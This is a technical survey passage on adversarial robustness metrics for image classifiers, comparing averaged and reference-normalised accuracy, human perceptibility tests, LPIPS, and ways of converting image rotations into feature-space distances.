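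Kaufmann and colleagues define robustness as expected accuracy against an adversary drawn at random from some population, which a plain average estimates directly. They do not say why they dropped the division by reference accuracy. They may have wanted to save computation, since UAR requires networks trained against every attack at several strengths, while UA2 needs only the model under test.

They checked that people could still recognise the pictures, rather than matching the attacks by difficulty. Human raters chose the right label for 95.4% of the unaltered pictures and 91.2% of the attacked ones. Accuracy was 93.4% under JPEG changes but 80.2% under the glitch attack, which shifts the colours within horizontal bars, and raters marked 16% of the glitch pictures as corrupted or ambiguous. Most of the pictures therefore remain readable, but the check does not put the eight attacks on one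 scale of difficulty.

One attack can decide a comparison based on a plain average. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend training against L2 noise rather than L∞ noise, partly because a ResNet-50 trained against L2 noise averages 13.9% accuracy over eight attacks and one trained against L∞ noise averages 10.0%. The JPEG attack accounts for the whole difference. The L2-trained network scores 39.7% against it and the L∞-trained network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4% respectively.

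An average can also hide a near-complete failure. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests models on these eight attacks and four others, and reports both the average accuracy and the accuracy when the attacker chooses the most harmful attack for each image. A network trained against L2 noise averages 44.25%, but its accuracy against that attacker is 0.1%.

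Fixing the strengths does not fix the search. Kaufmann and colleagues ran the same attacks with random settings and with settings optimised by gradient search:

| ResNet-50 | Random settings | Optimised settings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| Trained against L2 noise | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Trained against L∞ noise | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The standard network is the best of the three under random settings and the worst under optimised ones, even with the same perturbation sets. In another experiment, a random search with 1,000 tries per picture left average accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search cut it to 7.2%. Engstrom and colleagues found the opposite for rotations, where trying many angles worked much better than following gradients. This difference makes sense because most of these attacks have far more than three parameters.

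Even a gradient search may be too weak to find some models' errors. DINOv2, a large pretrained network, has the highest UA2 score in the main results, 27.7%. Under L∞ noise of 4/255, its accuracy was 15.3% with PGD but 0.0% with a stronger set of attacks. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the stronger set lowered accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight attacks used to compute UA2 also use PGD, so DINOv2's lead could be partly due to the weakness of the search.

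### Accuracy relative to the best defence for each attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, returned to dividing by a reference. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Their competitiveness ratio divides the model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy that any model could reach, and then averages the ratios:

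CR = 100 × average of [ acc(h, P) / acc*(P) ].

Here h is the model, P is one attack at one strength, and acc* is the best possible accuracy. Nobody knows acc*, so Dai and colleagues estimate it as the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained against that attack, averaged over three runs. A second version of the ratio takes the lowest value instead of the average.

UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, so levels with high reference accuracy count for more. The competitiveness ratio divides at each level first, so every level has the same weight. The imaginary model that fails wherever the reference falls to 60% or below matches the reference at four of the six L∞ levels and four of the six elastic levels. Its ratio is therefore 67 for both attacks, compared with UAR scores of 85 and 80. Its ratio for fog is still 100, because fog has no difficult levels and neither formula can correct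 for that.

Dividing first gives small differences too much weight at the hardest levels. In the strongest JPEG test on ImageNet-100, the reference accuracy is 1.1%, so a model that gets 2.2% right has a ratio of 200 at that level. A difference of about one picture in a hundred then counts as much as a very large difference at an easy level.

The best average ratio in the benchmark is 67.76, and every model has a ratio of 3.30 or lower on at least one attack, which is less than 4% of the accuracy of a network trained for that attack. Models struggle most with spatial attacks. No model has an average ratio above 38.48 for elastic warps or above 50.35 for StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels individually. Because each ratio is relative to a network trained for the attack, these results mean that existing defences transfer poorly to spatial attacks, not that spatial attacks are impossible to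 defend against.

The ranking leaves out rotations because Dai and colleagues exclude affine warps, which combine rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing, as much easier to defend against than StAdv. The warps may have looked easy because the test searched for harmful ones with PGD, which is often a weak attack on rotations, and limited the entries of the warp's matrix to 0.1. If this limits the change from an unwarped picture, the largest pure rotation is under 6 degrees, compared with 30 degrees in the earlier tests. Calibration by difficulty could have addressed the limit by widening the range until the reference accuracy fell far enough.

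The benchmark also uses difficulty as an axis. Dai and colleagues define the strength s of an attack as the error rate of the ResNet-18 trained against it, which puts noise, warps and colour changes on one scale. Their stability constant is the steepest change in a model's accuracy between two attacks of similar difficulty:

L = max |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|.

P₁ is an attack used in training (or no attack), P₂ is any attack in the benchmark, and their difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. A small constant is meant to show that a model's performance does not drop sharply under a new attack about as hard as a familiar one.

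In practice, the stability constant is very sensitive to small changes in measured difficulty. The model with the best lowest ratio has a constant of 4,947 and an accuracy of 72.47% on unaltered pictures. Its accuracy can hardly change by more than 72 points, so the two attacks that determine the constant must differ in difficulty by less than 0.015 points. The published value is consistent with a 49.47-point change in accuracy divided by a 0.01-point difference in difficulty, which is one picture in a test set of 10,000. If retraining the reference model widened that difference to 0.05 points, the same pair of attacks would give a fifth of the value.

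The 49-point change would mean that two attacks that are equally hard for the specialised networks differ greatly in difficulty for this model. Matching by difficulty sets a fair standard for comparing defences, but the matched attacks may not be equally hard for a given model.

### Forty-eight networks at the same nominal strength

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) shows what can happen without calibration. The experiment used 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits. Three had standard training, and the other 45 had adversarial training with one of three attacks at one of five strengths, with three random starts for each combination.

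All three attacks take a single step based on the loss gradient g. FGSM changes every pixel by ε. The "L2" attack adds ε · g/‖g‖₂ to the image and uses its own range of ε values. The "L∞" attack adds ε · g/‖g‖∞ and uses the same ε values as FGSM, but only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full ε. FGSM and the L∞ attack therefore have the same L∞ limit, but FGSM changes the image more overall. At ε = 8/255, the average L2 size of the change is 0.67 for FGSM and 0.16 for the L∞ attack.

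At that strength, the undefended networks lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the L∞ attack. The order reverses when the attacks are matched by the actual L2 size of their changes instead of by ε. At ε = 32/255, the L∞ attack makes a change of size 0.64, slightly smaller than that of FGSM at 8/255, but lowers the undefended networks' accuracy by 38.0 points.

The ranking of the defences also depends on the attack. The next table gives the accuracy lost at the second-highest strength, which is 16/255 for FGSM and the L∞ attack and 1.0 for the L2 attack.

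| Training | FGSM | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7 points | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| Against FGSM | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| Against the L2 attack | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| Against the L∞ attack | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |

The L∞-trained network is the worst of the three defended networks under every attack, including the L∞ attack it was trained on. It looks best when each network faces only the attack from its own training, losing 8.9 points against 18.6 and 22.0 for the others, because the L∞ attack is easy to defend against. Ismalej and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the networks' last hidden layer, where attacks at this strength moved the L∞-trained network's representations further than those of the other two.

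Of the other two networks, the FGSM-trained one loses less under FGSM, and the L2-trained one loses less under the L2 attack. The gap under the L2 attack is small here but grows to 7 points at the highest strength, where the FGSM-trained network loses 47.0 points and the L2-trained one loses 39.8. These networks are tiny, were trained on 1,000 images and were tested only with single-step attacks, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to larger models. Ismalej and colleagues suggest matching the attacks by the size of the change they actually make.

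The last column also shows a weakness in difficulty-based calibration. The best defence against the weak L∞ attack is training against FGSM, which gives 86.6% accuracy, compared with 82.1% from training against the L∞ attack itself. If the reference network were trained only on the L∞ attack, calibration would overestimate how hard the attack is to defend against.

### Calibrating a feature budget and a rotation

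Applying the recipe to Chen and colleagues' brain-scan tests would require a separate calibration for each kind of perturbation. For feature perturbations, the tester would train copies of a downstream classifier on perturbed feature vectors, using a different ε for each copy, and attack every copy at every ε with PGD. The highest accuracy among the copies at each ε would be the reference accuracy. For image transformations, the tester would do the same with rotation limits of, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 degrees, each paired with a shift limit, and would use a grid search to find the worst rotation and shift for each image.

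The tester would then pair attack strengths that have matching reference accuracies. If training reached 80% accuracy both at ε = 0.05 and at 20 degrees (invented numbers), these two strengths would form one level. Comparing a model's accuracy with the reference at each level would show how close the model comes to a specialised defence against feature changes and against rotations. Accuracy suits this comparison better than Chen and colleagues' RGR score, which probably has a different floor in each test.

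One difficulty is deciding which parts of the pipeline to train. With a frozen encoder, the rotation reference can only be trained on the vectors the encoder produces from rotated scans. Training the encoder as well would probably raise the reference accuracy, so a larger angle would match the same feature budget, but it would also change the feature space and therefore the meaning of ε. Since Chen and colleagues' classifiers all share one frozen encoder, it makes sense to freeze it in both calibrations and state that the match holds only for that encoder.

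Rotation may also be too easy to match a strong feature attack, as fog was. A large enough ε can ruin any classifier of feature vectors, but no rotation goes beyond 180 degrees. Kamath and colleagues' rotation-trained network was almost as accurate on randomly rotated pictures as on upright ones. Worst-case rotations would be harder, but if even those are too easy, the tester would have to drop the higher feature budgets, since dividing by the reference accuracy would not make the two ranges equivalent.

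A radiologist can judge whether a rotated scan is still readable, so the rule about confusing people can limit the range of rotations. A perturbed feature vector has no image to inspect, so the upper limit for feature perturbations would depend only on the reference accuracy.

Earlier results suggest how much the choice of reference network matters. Engstrom and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network had 69.2% accuracy under the worst rotations and shifts within their limits. Under the same limits, Tramèr and Boneh's rotation-trained network had about 83%. In Kang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 calibration, L∞ noise leaves a reference accuracy of 69% at roughly 8.5/255 and 83% at roughly 3.5/255, so the same rotation limits would match either amount of noise, depending on whose network served as the reference.

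These conversions are crude because the three groups used different networks and searches. The noise attack of Kang and colleagues also targets one randomly chosen wrong class, while the rotation tests count any error. A careful calibration would hold all of this constant, but its conversion between degrees and ε would still apply only to the reference network, training method and search it used.

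## Matching perturbations by what people see

Calibration by difficulty gives a conversion between noise and rotation that holds only for one network and training method. Human viewers can provide a measure that doesn't depend on the networks being tested, if two perturbations count as equally large when viewers notice them equally often. But researchers have asked viewers different questions, such as whether two pictures differ, whether a single picture looks unmodified, and what object it shows. Viewers can notice that a photograph has been rotated and still easily recognize the object in it.

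### How often viewers notice a change

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured how visible attacks are with a same-or-different test. Online participants saw two ImageNet-100 pictures for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank screen. Some pairs were identical, and others showed an original and a version altered to fool a network trained against the same attack. An attack's perceptibility is the share of its altered pairs that participants called different. Participants also called 4.1% of the identical pairs different, so a perceptibility of 6% or 7% is close to the minimum.

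The test used three bounds for each of five established attacks: L∞ noise, L2 noise, JPEG changes, the StAdv warp and ReColorAdv, which changes the picture's colours. Laidlaw and colleagues added two attacks of their own, PPGD and LPA, which limit the change as measured by LPIPS, a learned distance. They collected about 14,000 judgments, roughly 670 per attack at each bound.

The table lists results for the small, medium and large bounds in that order. The last column gives the error rate of a network trained against the attack in question.

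| Attack | Bounds | Noticed | Network errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise | 2, 4, 8 | 7%, 11%, 39% | 30.4%, 44.3%, 55.7% |
| L2 noise | 600, 1,200, 2,400 | 8%, 12%, 51% | 40.6%, 59.0%, 88.5% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6%, 16%, 51% | 19.5%, 25.2%, 44.0% |
| StAdv (warp) | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8%, 17%, 37% | 28.1%, 34.7%, 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14%, 42%, 75% | 14.8%, 30.8%, 71.1% |
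| PPGD | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7%, 9%, 25% | 47.9%, 68.6%, 91.8% |
| LPA | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14%, 27%, 45% | 76.5%, 98.4%, 100.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues describe bounds with the same label, such as "medium", as similarly visible, but recolouring is an exception. At the medium bound, viewers noticed recolouring 42% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the other four established attacks. A medium recolouring is about as visible as a large warp or large L∞ noise, so a comparison at the medium bounds favours the recolouring attack.

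It is better to match the attacks by the measured percentage of changes that viewers notice. When viewers notice 11% to 17% of the changes, L2 noise causes the highest error rate of the five established attacks, at 59.0%. The rate is 44.3% for L∞ noise, 34.7% for warps, 25.2% for JPEG changes and 14.8% for recolouring, now at its small bound. LPA causes a 76.5% error rate at a similar visibility.

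These error rates include mistakes that the networks make without any attack. The L2-trained network gets 24.7% of unaltered pictures wrong, the warp-trained one 22.9% and the JPEG-trained one 15.2%. At the medium bounds, L2 noise therefore adds about 34 percentage points of error, warps 12 and JPEG changes 10. L2 noise still adds the most error, but the gap between warps and JPEG changes nearly disappears.

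As with calibration by difficulty, the error rates depend on the trained network. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against warps at the test bound had 53.9% accuracy under those warps, while one trained at twice the bound had 76.1%.

### Estimating visibility with LPIPS

It would be slow to run such an experiment for every attack, so researchers often estimate visibility with a formula. The best known is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It compares two pictures as follows:

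1. Run both pictures through an image network, such as AlexNet, and record the output of several layers. At each position in a layer, the output is a list of numbers, one per channel.
2. Rescale each list to length 1.
3. At each position, subtract one picture's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average the results over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

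As a formula,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ) ‖².

Nₗ is the number of positions in layer l, aₗₚ and bₗₚ are the two rescaled lists at position p, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With all weights equal to 1, a position contributes 0 if the two lists are proportional and 2 if no channel is active in both.

Zhang and colleagues fit the weights to human judgments. Laidlaw and colleagues set them all to 1 and take the square root of the sum, so a distance of 0.5 in their version would be 0.25 in the formula above. Distances also depend on the network, and AlexNet's are about twice as large as ResNet-50's. An LPIPS budget is therefore meaningful only when the network and the version of the formula are specified.

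To check the metric, Zhang and colleagues asked people which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Distances between AlexNet features, without fitted weights, matched people's choices 68.9% of the time, and L2 distances matched them 63.2% of the time. AlexNet is therefore about 79% of the way from guessing to human agreement, and L2 about 55%.

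*JLD* (October 2026) tested a new metric of the same name, which matched viewers' preferences in 93.3% of comparisons with a clear human preference. A version of LPIPS matched them in 82.9%, barely more than the 81.2% for PSNR, a simple measure based on L2 distance.

In the same-or-different test, the average LPIPS distance of each attack, computed with AlexNet, correlated strongly with its perceptibility (r = 0.94). This is good evidence that LPIPS works as a rough common scale, but a correlation between averages is weak evidence about individual images. Attacks with the same LPIPS limit can also differ in visibility. At a limit of 0.5, viewers noticed 9% of the PPGD changes and 27% of the LPA changes. LPA may make changes that come closer to the limit, or it may find changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates.

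The experiment did not include rotations. StAdv makes small local warps, whereas a rotation moves the whole image. Viewers who see the original and rotated images within seconds of each other would probably notice a rotation of even a few degrees.

LPIPS is also less reliable when a picture is shifted. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* shows that a one-pixel shift, which viewers cannot see, can change which of two pictures LPIPS rates as closer to a reference. In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), shifting the 64-pixel reference patches by two pixels made LPIPS worse at predicting people's same-or-different judgments. The score fell by about 7 points for the AlexNet version without fitted weights, the kind used in the visibility study, and by about 3 points for the version with fitted weights. Two older metrics lost about 18 points, so LPIPS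 tolerates shifts better than they do, but it may still overstate how visible small shifts are.

### Adding a small warp to pixel noise

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) had already used LPIPS to score attacks that combine noise with spatial changes. The attacks allowed noise up to 8/255, rotations up to 7.5 degrees, shifts up to 3.2 pixels and local warps up to 1.6 pixels. A CIFAR-10 network trained against noise had 38.1% accuracy under noise, 58.9% under rotations and shifts, and 18.7% under all three together. The attacks searched for rotations with PGD, which often misses the worst angles, so the last two figures may be too high.

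They report perceptual scores only for mixtures of noise and warps, which they tested on a network trained against both. The last column uses SSIM, an older similarity measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Lower scores in the last two columns mean the altered pictures are closer to the originals.

| Noise limit | Warp limit | Accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
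|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | None | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| None | 1.6 pixels | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 4/255 | 0.8 pixels | 28.2% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 pixels | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 pixels | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding a warp of up to 0.4 pixels to the full noise lowers accuracy by 13 points, yet the pictures are slightly closer to the originals. This can happen because the attack tries to increase the network's loss, not the perceptual distance. In another test, Jordan and colleagues removed the limits and searched for the smallest change, measured by LPIPS, that would fool a noise-trained network. Allowing warps as well as noise reduced the average LPIPS distance needed by about a third.

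They collected no human judgments, so these results show only that the mixed attacks are closer to the original images under two distance formulas. If LPIPS overstates how visible movement is, the mixed attacks' advantage would be larger for real viewers. The distances are also averages measured after the attack, not limits on the attacker. A tester could plot accuracy against them, but two attacks with the same average distance may have been allowed very different amounts of change.

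### Whether a picture looks unmodified

A person who receives an altered picture usually has no original to compare it with. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) therefore had 346 participants rate single pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each participant rated 50 unmodified pictures and 50 produced by one of six attacks. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. None limits the pixel changes by a norm.

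None of the six attacks counted as imperceptible, which required showing that the average ratings of unmodified and attacked pictures differed by no more than 0.2.

| Attack | Type | Unmodified | Attacked | Gap | Network fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14.2% |
| cAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 30.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92.2% |
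| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45.2% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8.1% |
| ACA | Diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 42.8% |

A failed equivalence test doesn't by itself prove a difference, but even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, which may have required larger changes than a standard network would. The attack that fooled the network most often was also the most obvious to viewers, so success rates alone are a poor way to compare the attacks.

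Ratings of unmodified pictures also depended on what else participants saw. They averaged around 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the experiments but only 0.59 when shown alongside AdvPP pictures, probably because AdvPP's subtler changes made viewers more suspicious. Comparing the gaps between ratings of unmodified and attacked pictures is therefore safer than comparing the ratings of attacked pictures alone.

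Automated metrics were poor substitutes for viewers' judgments here. A combined ranking from eight automated scores put Natural Color Fool first for image quality, although viewers found it the most obviously modified. Fazlija and colleagues also tried 15 metrics that compare each picture with its original. Even the most consistent of these rarely correlated above 0.3 with the ratings of individual pictures. The much higher correlation for LPIPS was based on averages over whole attacks and on a different question.

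### Whether viewers can still recognise the object

A third approach is to accept that viewers will notice the change and test whether they can still name the object. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this with both people and networks in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They first replaced the usual severity setting because the same setting can have opposite effects. For example, brightening may make the object easier to see in a dark picture, but it hides the object in a pale one.

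Their horizontal axis is the visual information lost:

Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF).

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives in the altered one. Δ measures the loss, from 0 for an unchanged picture to 1 when nothing survives. Shen and colleagues draw random settings for each corruption, calculate Δ for every resulting picture, and fit a smooth, falling curve to accuracy against Δ. The robustness score is the area under this curve from 0 to 1.

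The study used 14 corruptions, including noise, blur, frost and colour changes. Its 7,718 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, giving about 70,000 answers for corrupted pictures and 50,000 for originals. A network's human-relative score is the fraction of the area under the human accuracy curve that also lies under the network's curve, so it reaches 1 only if the network is at least as accurate as people at every Δ.

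None of the 21 networks reached 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise. The best three were more accurate than people when Δ exceeded 0.85, but less accurate over much of the range below that.

The new axis also shows that the usual severity levels are uneven. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark with five levels per corruption, covers only 44% of the range of Δ for Gaussian noise and has almost no pictures with Δ below 0.5. The ranking of two networks trained on pictures with altered textures reverses when they are compared over the whole range.

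Equal Δ does not always mean equal difficulty for people. The human curves for four kinds of noise are statistically indistinguishable, as are those for five kinds of blur. But across all 14 corruptions, several curves differ clearly in where and how fast they fall.

Shen and colleagues state that VIF restricts the method to pixel-level corruptions, which excludes rotations. VIF compares corresponding places in the two pictures, so it would count a rotated object as lost information even though the whole object is still there. A tester could instead use human accuracy as the axis, pairing a noise level with a rotation if people recognised objects equally often under both.

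### Measuring movement towards another class

Asking people about every picture is expensive, so Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, a 2025 conference paper, use labelled examples to estimate whether a change threatens the true label. Their projected displacement measures how far a change δ moves a picture x towards pictures of other classes. With their default settings,

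threat(x, δ) = max 2 · ⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩ / ‖x̃ − x‖².

Here x̃ runs over 50 training pictures from each of the other classes, ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, and negative values count as zero. Moving halfway to one of these pictures gives a threat of at least 1. Unlike a norm, the measure depends on the direction of the change and on the picture, so δ and −δ can have very different threats.

In one example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all have an L∞ norm of 240/255. Their threats are 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, 0.82 for Gaussian noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change that turns the picture into another class. The ordering is sensible, but the threat for motion blur exceeds the limit of 1 that Muthukumar and colleagues use to separate low from high threat, even though the blurred picture still shows a rose hip.

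Limiting the threat as well as the norm can change the ranking of networks. Under L∞ noise of 16/255, XCiT-L12 ranks last of six networks, with 4% accuracy. When the threat must also be 16/255 or less, its accuracy is 17% and it ranks fifth. Part of the rise may be due to a weaker search, because the attack first searches for L∞ noise and then shrinks it to fit the threat limit.

Muthukumar and colleagues list rotations and translations among the changes that preserve the label, but their 30 types of test corruption include neither. The formula suggests rotations would be a problem because the measure, though it depends on direction, still compares pixels at fixed positions. If a rotated picture, the original and a picture from another class have equal contrast and no pixel-by-pixel correlation, the threat in the direction of the other picture is 1, as it would be if an unrelated picture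 had replaced the original. The maximum over thousands of reference pictures would probably be higher.

### A rotation under the three standards

The following examples are illustrations, not experimental results.

| Change | Noticed next to the original? | Looks unmodified on its own? | Same object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel noise | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Strong pixel noise | Yes | No | Yes |
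| Photograph tilted by 20 degrees | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Handwritten 6 turned upside down | Yes | Yes | No |

A perturbation can pass one test and fail another. The upside-down 6 looks natural but is now read as a 9, while the noisy photograph looks wrong but keeps its label. In papers, "imperceptible" or "visually similar" sometimes means only that people can still identify the object, which is also what the human check in ImageNet-UA measured.

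The choice of standard changes how much noise should be matched with a given rotation. If viewers must not notice a difference, the tester can allow faint noise but hardly any rotation. If they only need to recognise the object, both ranges can be much wider, and for many objects every angle is acceptable. If the image must look natural, the limits depend on how people normally take such pictures, since tilt is ordinary in a holiday photograph but not in a passport photograph. Recognition is usually the most relevant standard for a classifier that has to keep the right label, but noticeability matters more if an attacker has to avoid suspicion.

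### Why a changed feature vector has no visibility

None of these tests applies directly to a feature-space perturbation, because changing a brain scan's features does not change the scan itself. A decoder could turn the altered features into an image, but viewers would then be judging the decoder as well as the perturbation.

LPIPS does not avoid this problem, even though it also measures distances between the outputs of a network. It compares activations at every position in several layers, and a perturbation of the final vector leaves all the earlier layers unchanged. The human judgments that support LPIPS also concern outputs computed from actual images, so they give no reason to think that an equally large change made directly to a feature vector would correspond to an equally visible change in an image.

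Projected displacement is easier to transfer because it needs only labelled vectors. A tester could measure how far a perturbation moves one scan's features towards those of scans with another diagnosis, and stop at the halfway point. The result would hold for only one encoder. It would also leave the true label uncertain, because a radiologist can't confirm a diagnosis for a vector that no scan produces.

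## Following an image change into the feature vector

A tester can measure a rotation in feature units by passing the original and rotated images through the encoder and computing the distance between the two vectors. This distance, the feature displacement, has the same units as a feature-space ε, so a plot can show rotations and feature attacks on the same horizontal axis. The conversion takes little compute and no extra training. It also does not need viewers, who cannot judge a change to a feature vector. However, it gives only the length of the change, and a classifier's response also depends on the direction.

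### How far a rotation moves the vector

Let f be the encoder, including the standardisation of its features, and let R_θ x be the image x after a rotation by θ. The displacement is

D(θ) = ‖ f(R_θ x) − f(x) ‖₂.

For a small angle, the change in the vector is approximately

f(R_θ x) − f(x) ≈ J(x) · v(x) · θ.

Here v(x) is the rate at which each pixel value changes as the image starts to turn, and J(x), the encoder's Jacobian, describes how sensitive each feature is to each pixel value. With 512 features and 150,528 pixel values, J(x) has about 77 million entries. The tester can estimate the product J(x)v(x) without computing them, by encoding the image at rotations of 0 and 1 degrees.

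Both v(x) and J(x) depend on the image, and J(x) also depends on the encoder. Like the path lengths measured in image space, v(x) is zero for a disc that turns about its centre and large for a fine texture. An encoder trained on rotated images may barely respond to a rotation that changes thousands of pixels, while another encoder's feature vector moves a long way. The displacement caused by a 10-degree rotation therefore varies with the image and the encoder, so a tester should report its spread over images for each encoder.

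Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026), in *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, compared the features of original pictures with those of rotated, mirrored, recoloured and edited versions. Multiplying the features by one learned matrix, which makes the displacement depend on the starting vector, often reproduced the change. Adding one fixed vector failed for several kinds of change. The learned maps still underestimated large displacements. The linear map's prediction grew by only about 0.77 units for each extra unit of real displacement, so measuring the displacement is safer than predicting it.

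The first-order formula fails at large angles because the feature vector follows a curve as the image rotates. A full turn restores the image, apart from any lost corners, so the curve returns to its start. A quarter turn may move the feature vector of a handwritten 0 further from its start than a half turn does, since a 0 looks much the same upside down. Two very different angles can therefore fall at the same point on an axis of displacement.

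The measured displacement also depends on the choice of layer. The last feature map that Krey and colleagues take from ConvNeXt, an image network, is a grid of 9 by 9 positions with 1,024 features at each. A quarter turn moves the content of the picture to other positions, so subtracting the grids position by position would give a large displacement even if every local vector stayed the same. Krey and colleagues therefore rearrange the positions to match the turn before they fit their maps. ResNet-18, the encoder in the brain-scan tests, averages over all positions before it returns its 512 features, so it avoids this problem.

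### Equal distances in 512 dimensions

A standardised vector of 512 features has a typical length of √512, or about 22.6. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 moves it by 2.26, or 10% of that length. The vectors of two scans drawn at random are typically √(2 × 512) = 32 units apart, so the attack covers about 7% of that distance.

Suppose a 12-degree rotation moves the typical scan's feature vector by 2.26 (an invented number), the same distance as the FGSM step. The two changes are still unlikely to be equally hard for a classifier. For a linear unit with 512 equal weights, the FGSM step shifts the output about 23 times as far as a typical displacement of the same length in a random direction.

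A rotation probably falls between these two cases. The features that respond to a tilt may also help to separate the classes, so the direction of the feature change is not random. But the tester cannot choose that direction freely. Near the original image, the only options are clockwise and anticlockwise, and if one lowers a linear classifier's score, the other raises it. Adding shifts turns the curve into a three-dimensional surface, whereas FGSM selects from the 2⁵¹² corners of a box.

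For a linear classifier with weights w, the tester can correct for direction by measuring only the part of the displacement Δ that changes the score, w · Δ / ‖w‖₂. The tester can then directly compare the harm from a rotation with the harm from an FGSM step. This measurement depends on the classifier as well as the perturbation, so each of the five brain-scan models would need its own conversion. The measurement would be only approximate for a classifier with a curved decision boundary.

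Krey and colleagues found that the direction of a feature shift also matters when features are turned back into pictures. They measured the length of the shift that a learned map produced and generated random shifts of half, equal and double that length. With ConvNeXt, the learned shifts gave better pictures than random shifts of any of the three lengths. With the other two networks, SwinV2 and DINOv3, random shifts of half the length did about as well as the learned shifts or slightly better, but those of equal or double length did worse. The comparison concerns picture quality rather than classification accuracy, and the decoder may account for part of the learned shifts' advantage.

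### A radius for a range of changes

A displacement describes one altered image, while a robustness test usually covers many strengths. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, therefore looked for a single number to describe how far an encoder scatters all the altered versions of a picture. Their April 2026 study covers encoders that rescale every feature vector to length 1. They require five properties of the measure:

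1. It always lies between 0 and 1, and higher values mean less robustness.
2. It cannot fall when the tester allows a wider range of changes.
3. It is 0 if every altered version has the same vector as the original.
4. It is 1 if the vectors of some of the versions add up to zero, as they do when they point evenly in all directions.
5. It stays the same if all the feature vectors rotate together in feature space.

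The last property concerns rotations of feature space, not rotations of the picture. It matters here because an L2 distance has it but an L∞ budget doesn't. A change of 0.1 to each of 512 features has an L∞ norm of 0.1, but after a rotation of feature space the same change could fall entirely on one feature and have an L∞ norm of 2.26.

The largest distance between any two versions, divided by 2, satisfies every property except the fourth. Three vectors at 120 degrees to one another add up to zero, but this measure gives them only 0.87, and the corresponding measure based on cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) gives 0.75. Liu and colleagues instead use DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the vectors. It equals 1 for these three vectors and satisfies all five properties. They estimate it from five evenly spaced strengths. In a test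 with JPEG compression, five were enough to come close to the final value, while about 20 were needed when the strengths were chosen at random.

The tests covered six encoders from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families and nine kinds of image change, including compression, blur, fog and noise. Elastic distortion was the closest to a geometric change, and the tests included no rotations. For two encoders of the same design and size, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for DINO v2. Under defocus blur, DINO v2 had the larger average radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP.

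The radius, which runs from 0 to 1, depends on how closely an encoder packs its vectors together, so it is not a common scale for comparing encoders. Adding the same large vector to every output and rescaling to length 1 would shrink every radius, but it would also shrink the differences between classes. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would have a perfect score of 0 and be useless. Liu and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained an encoder only to keep altered pictures close to their originals, which improved robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. Adding a second training term that kept the new vectors close to the old encoder's vectors largely prevented the drop in accuracy.

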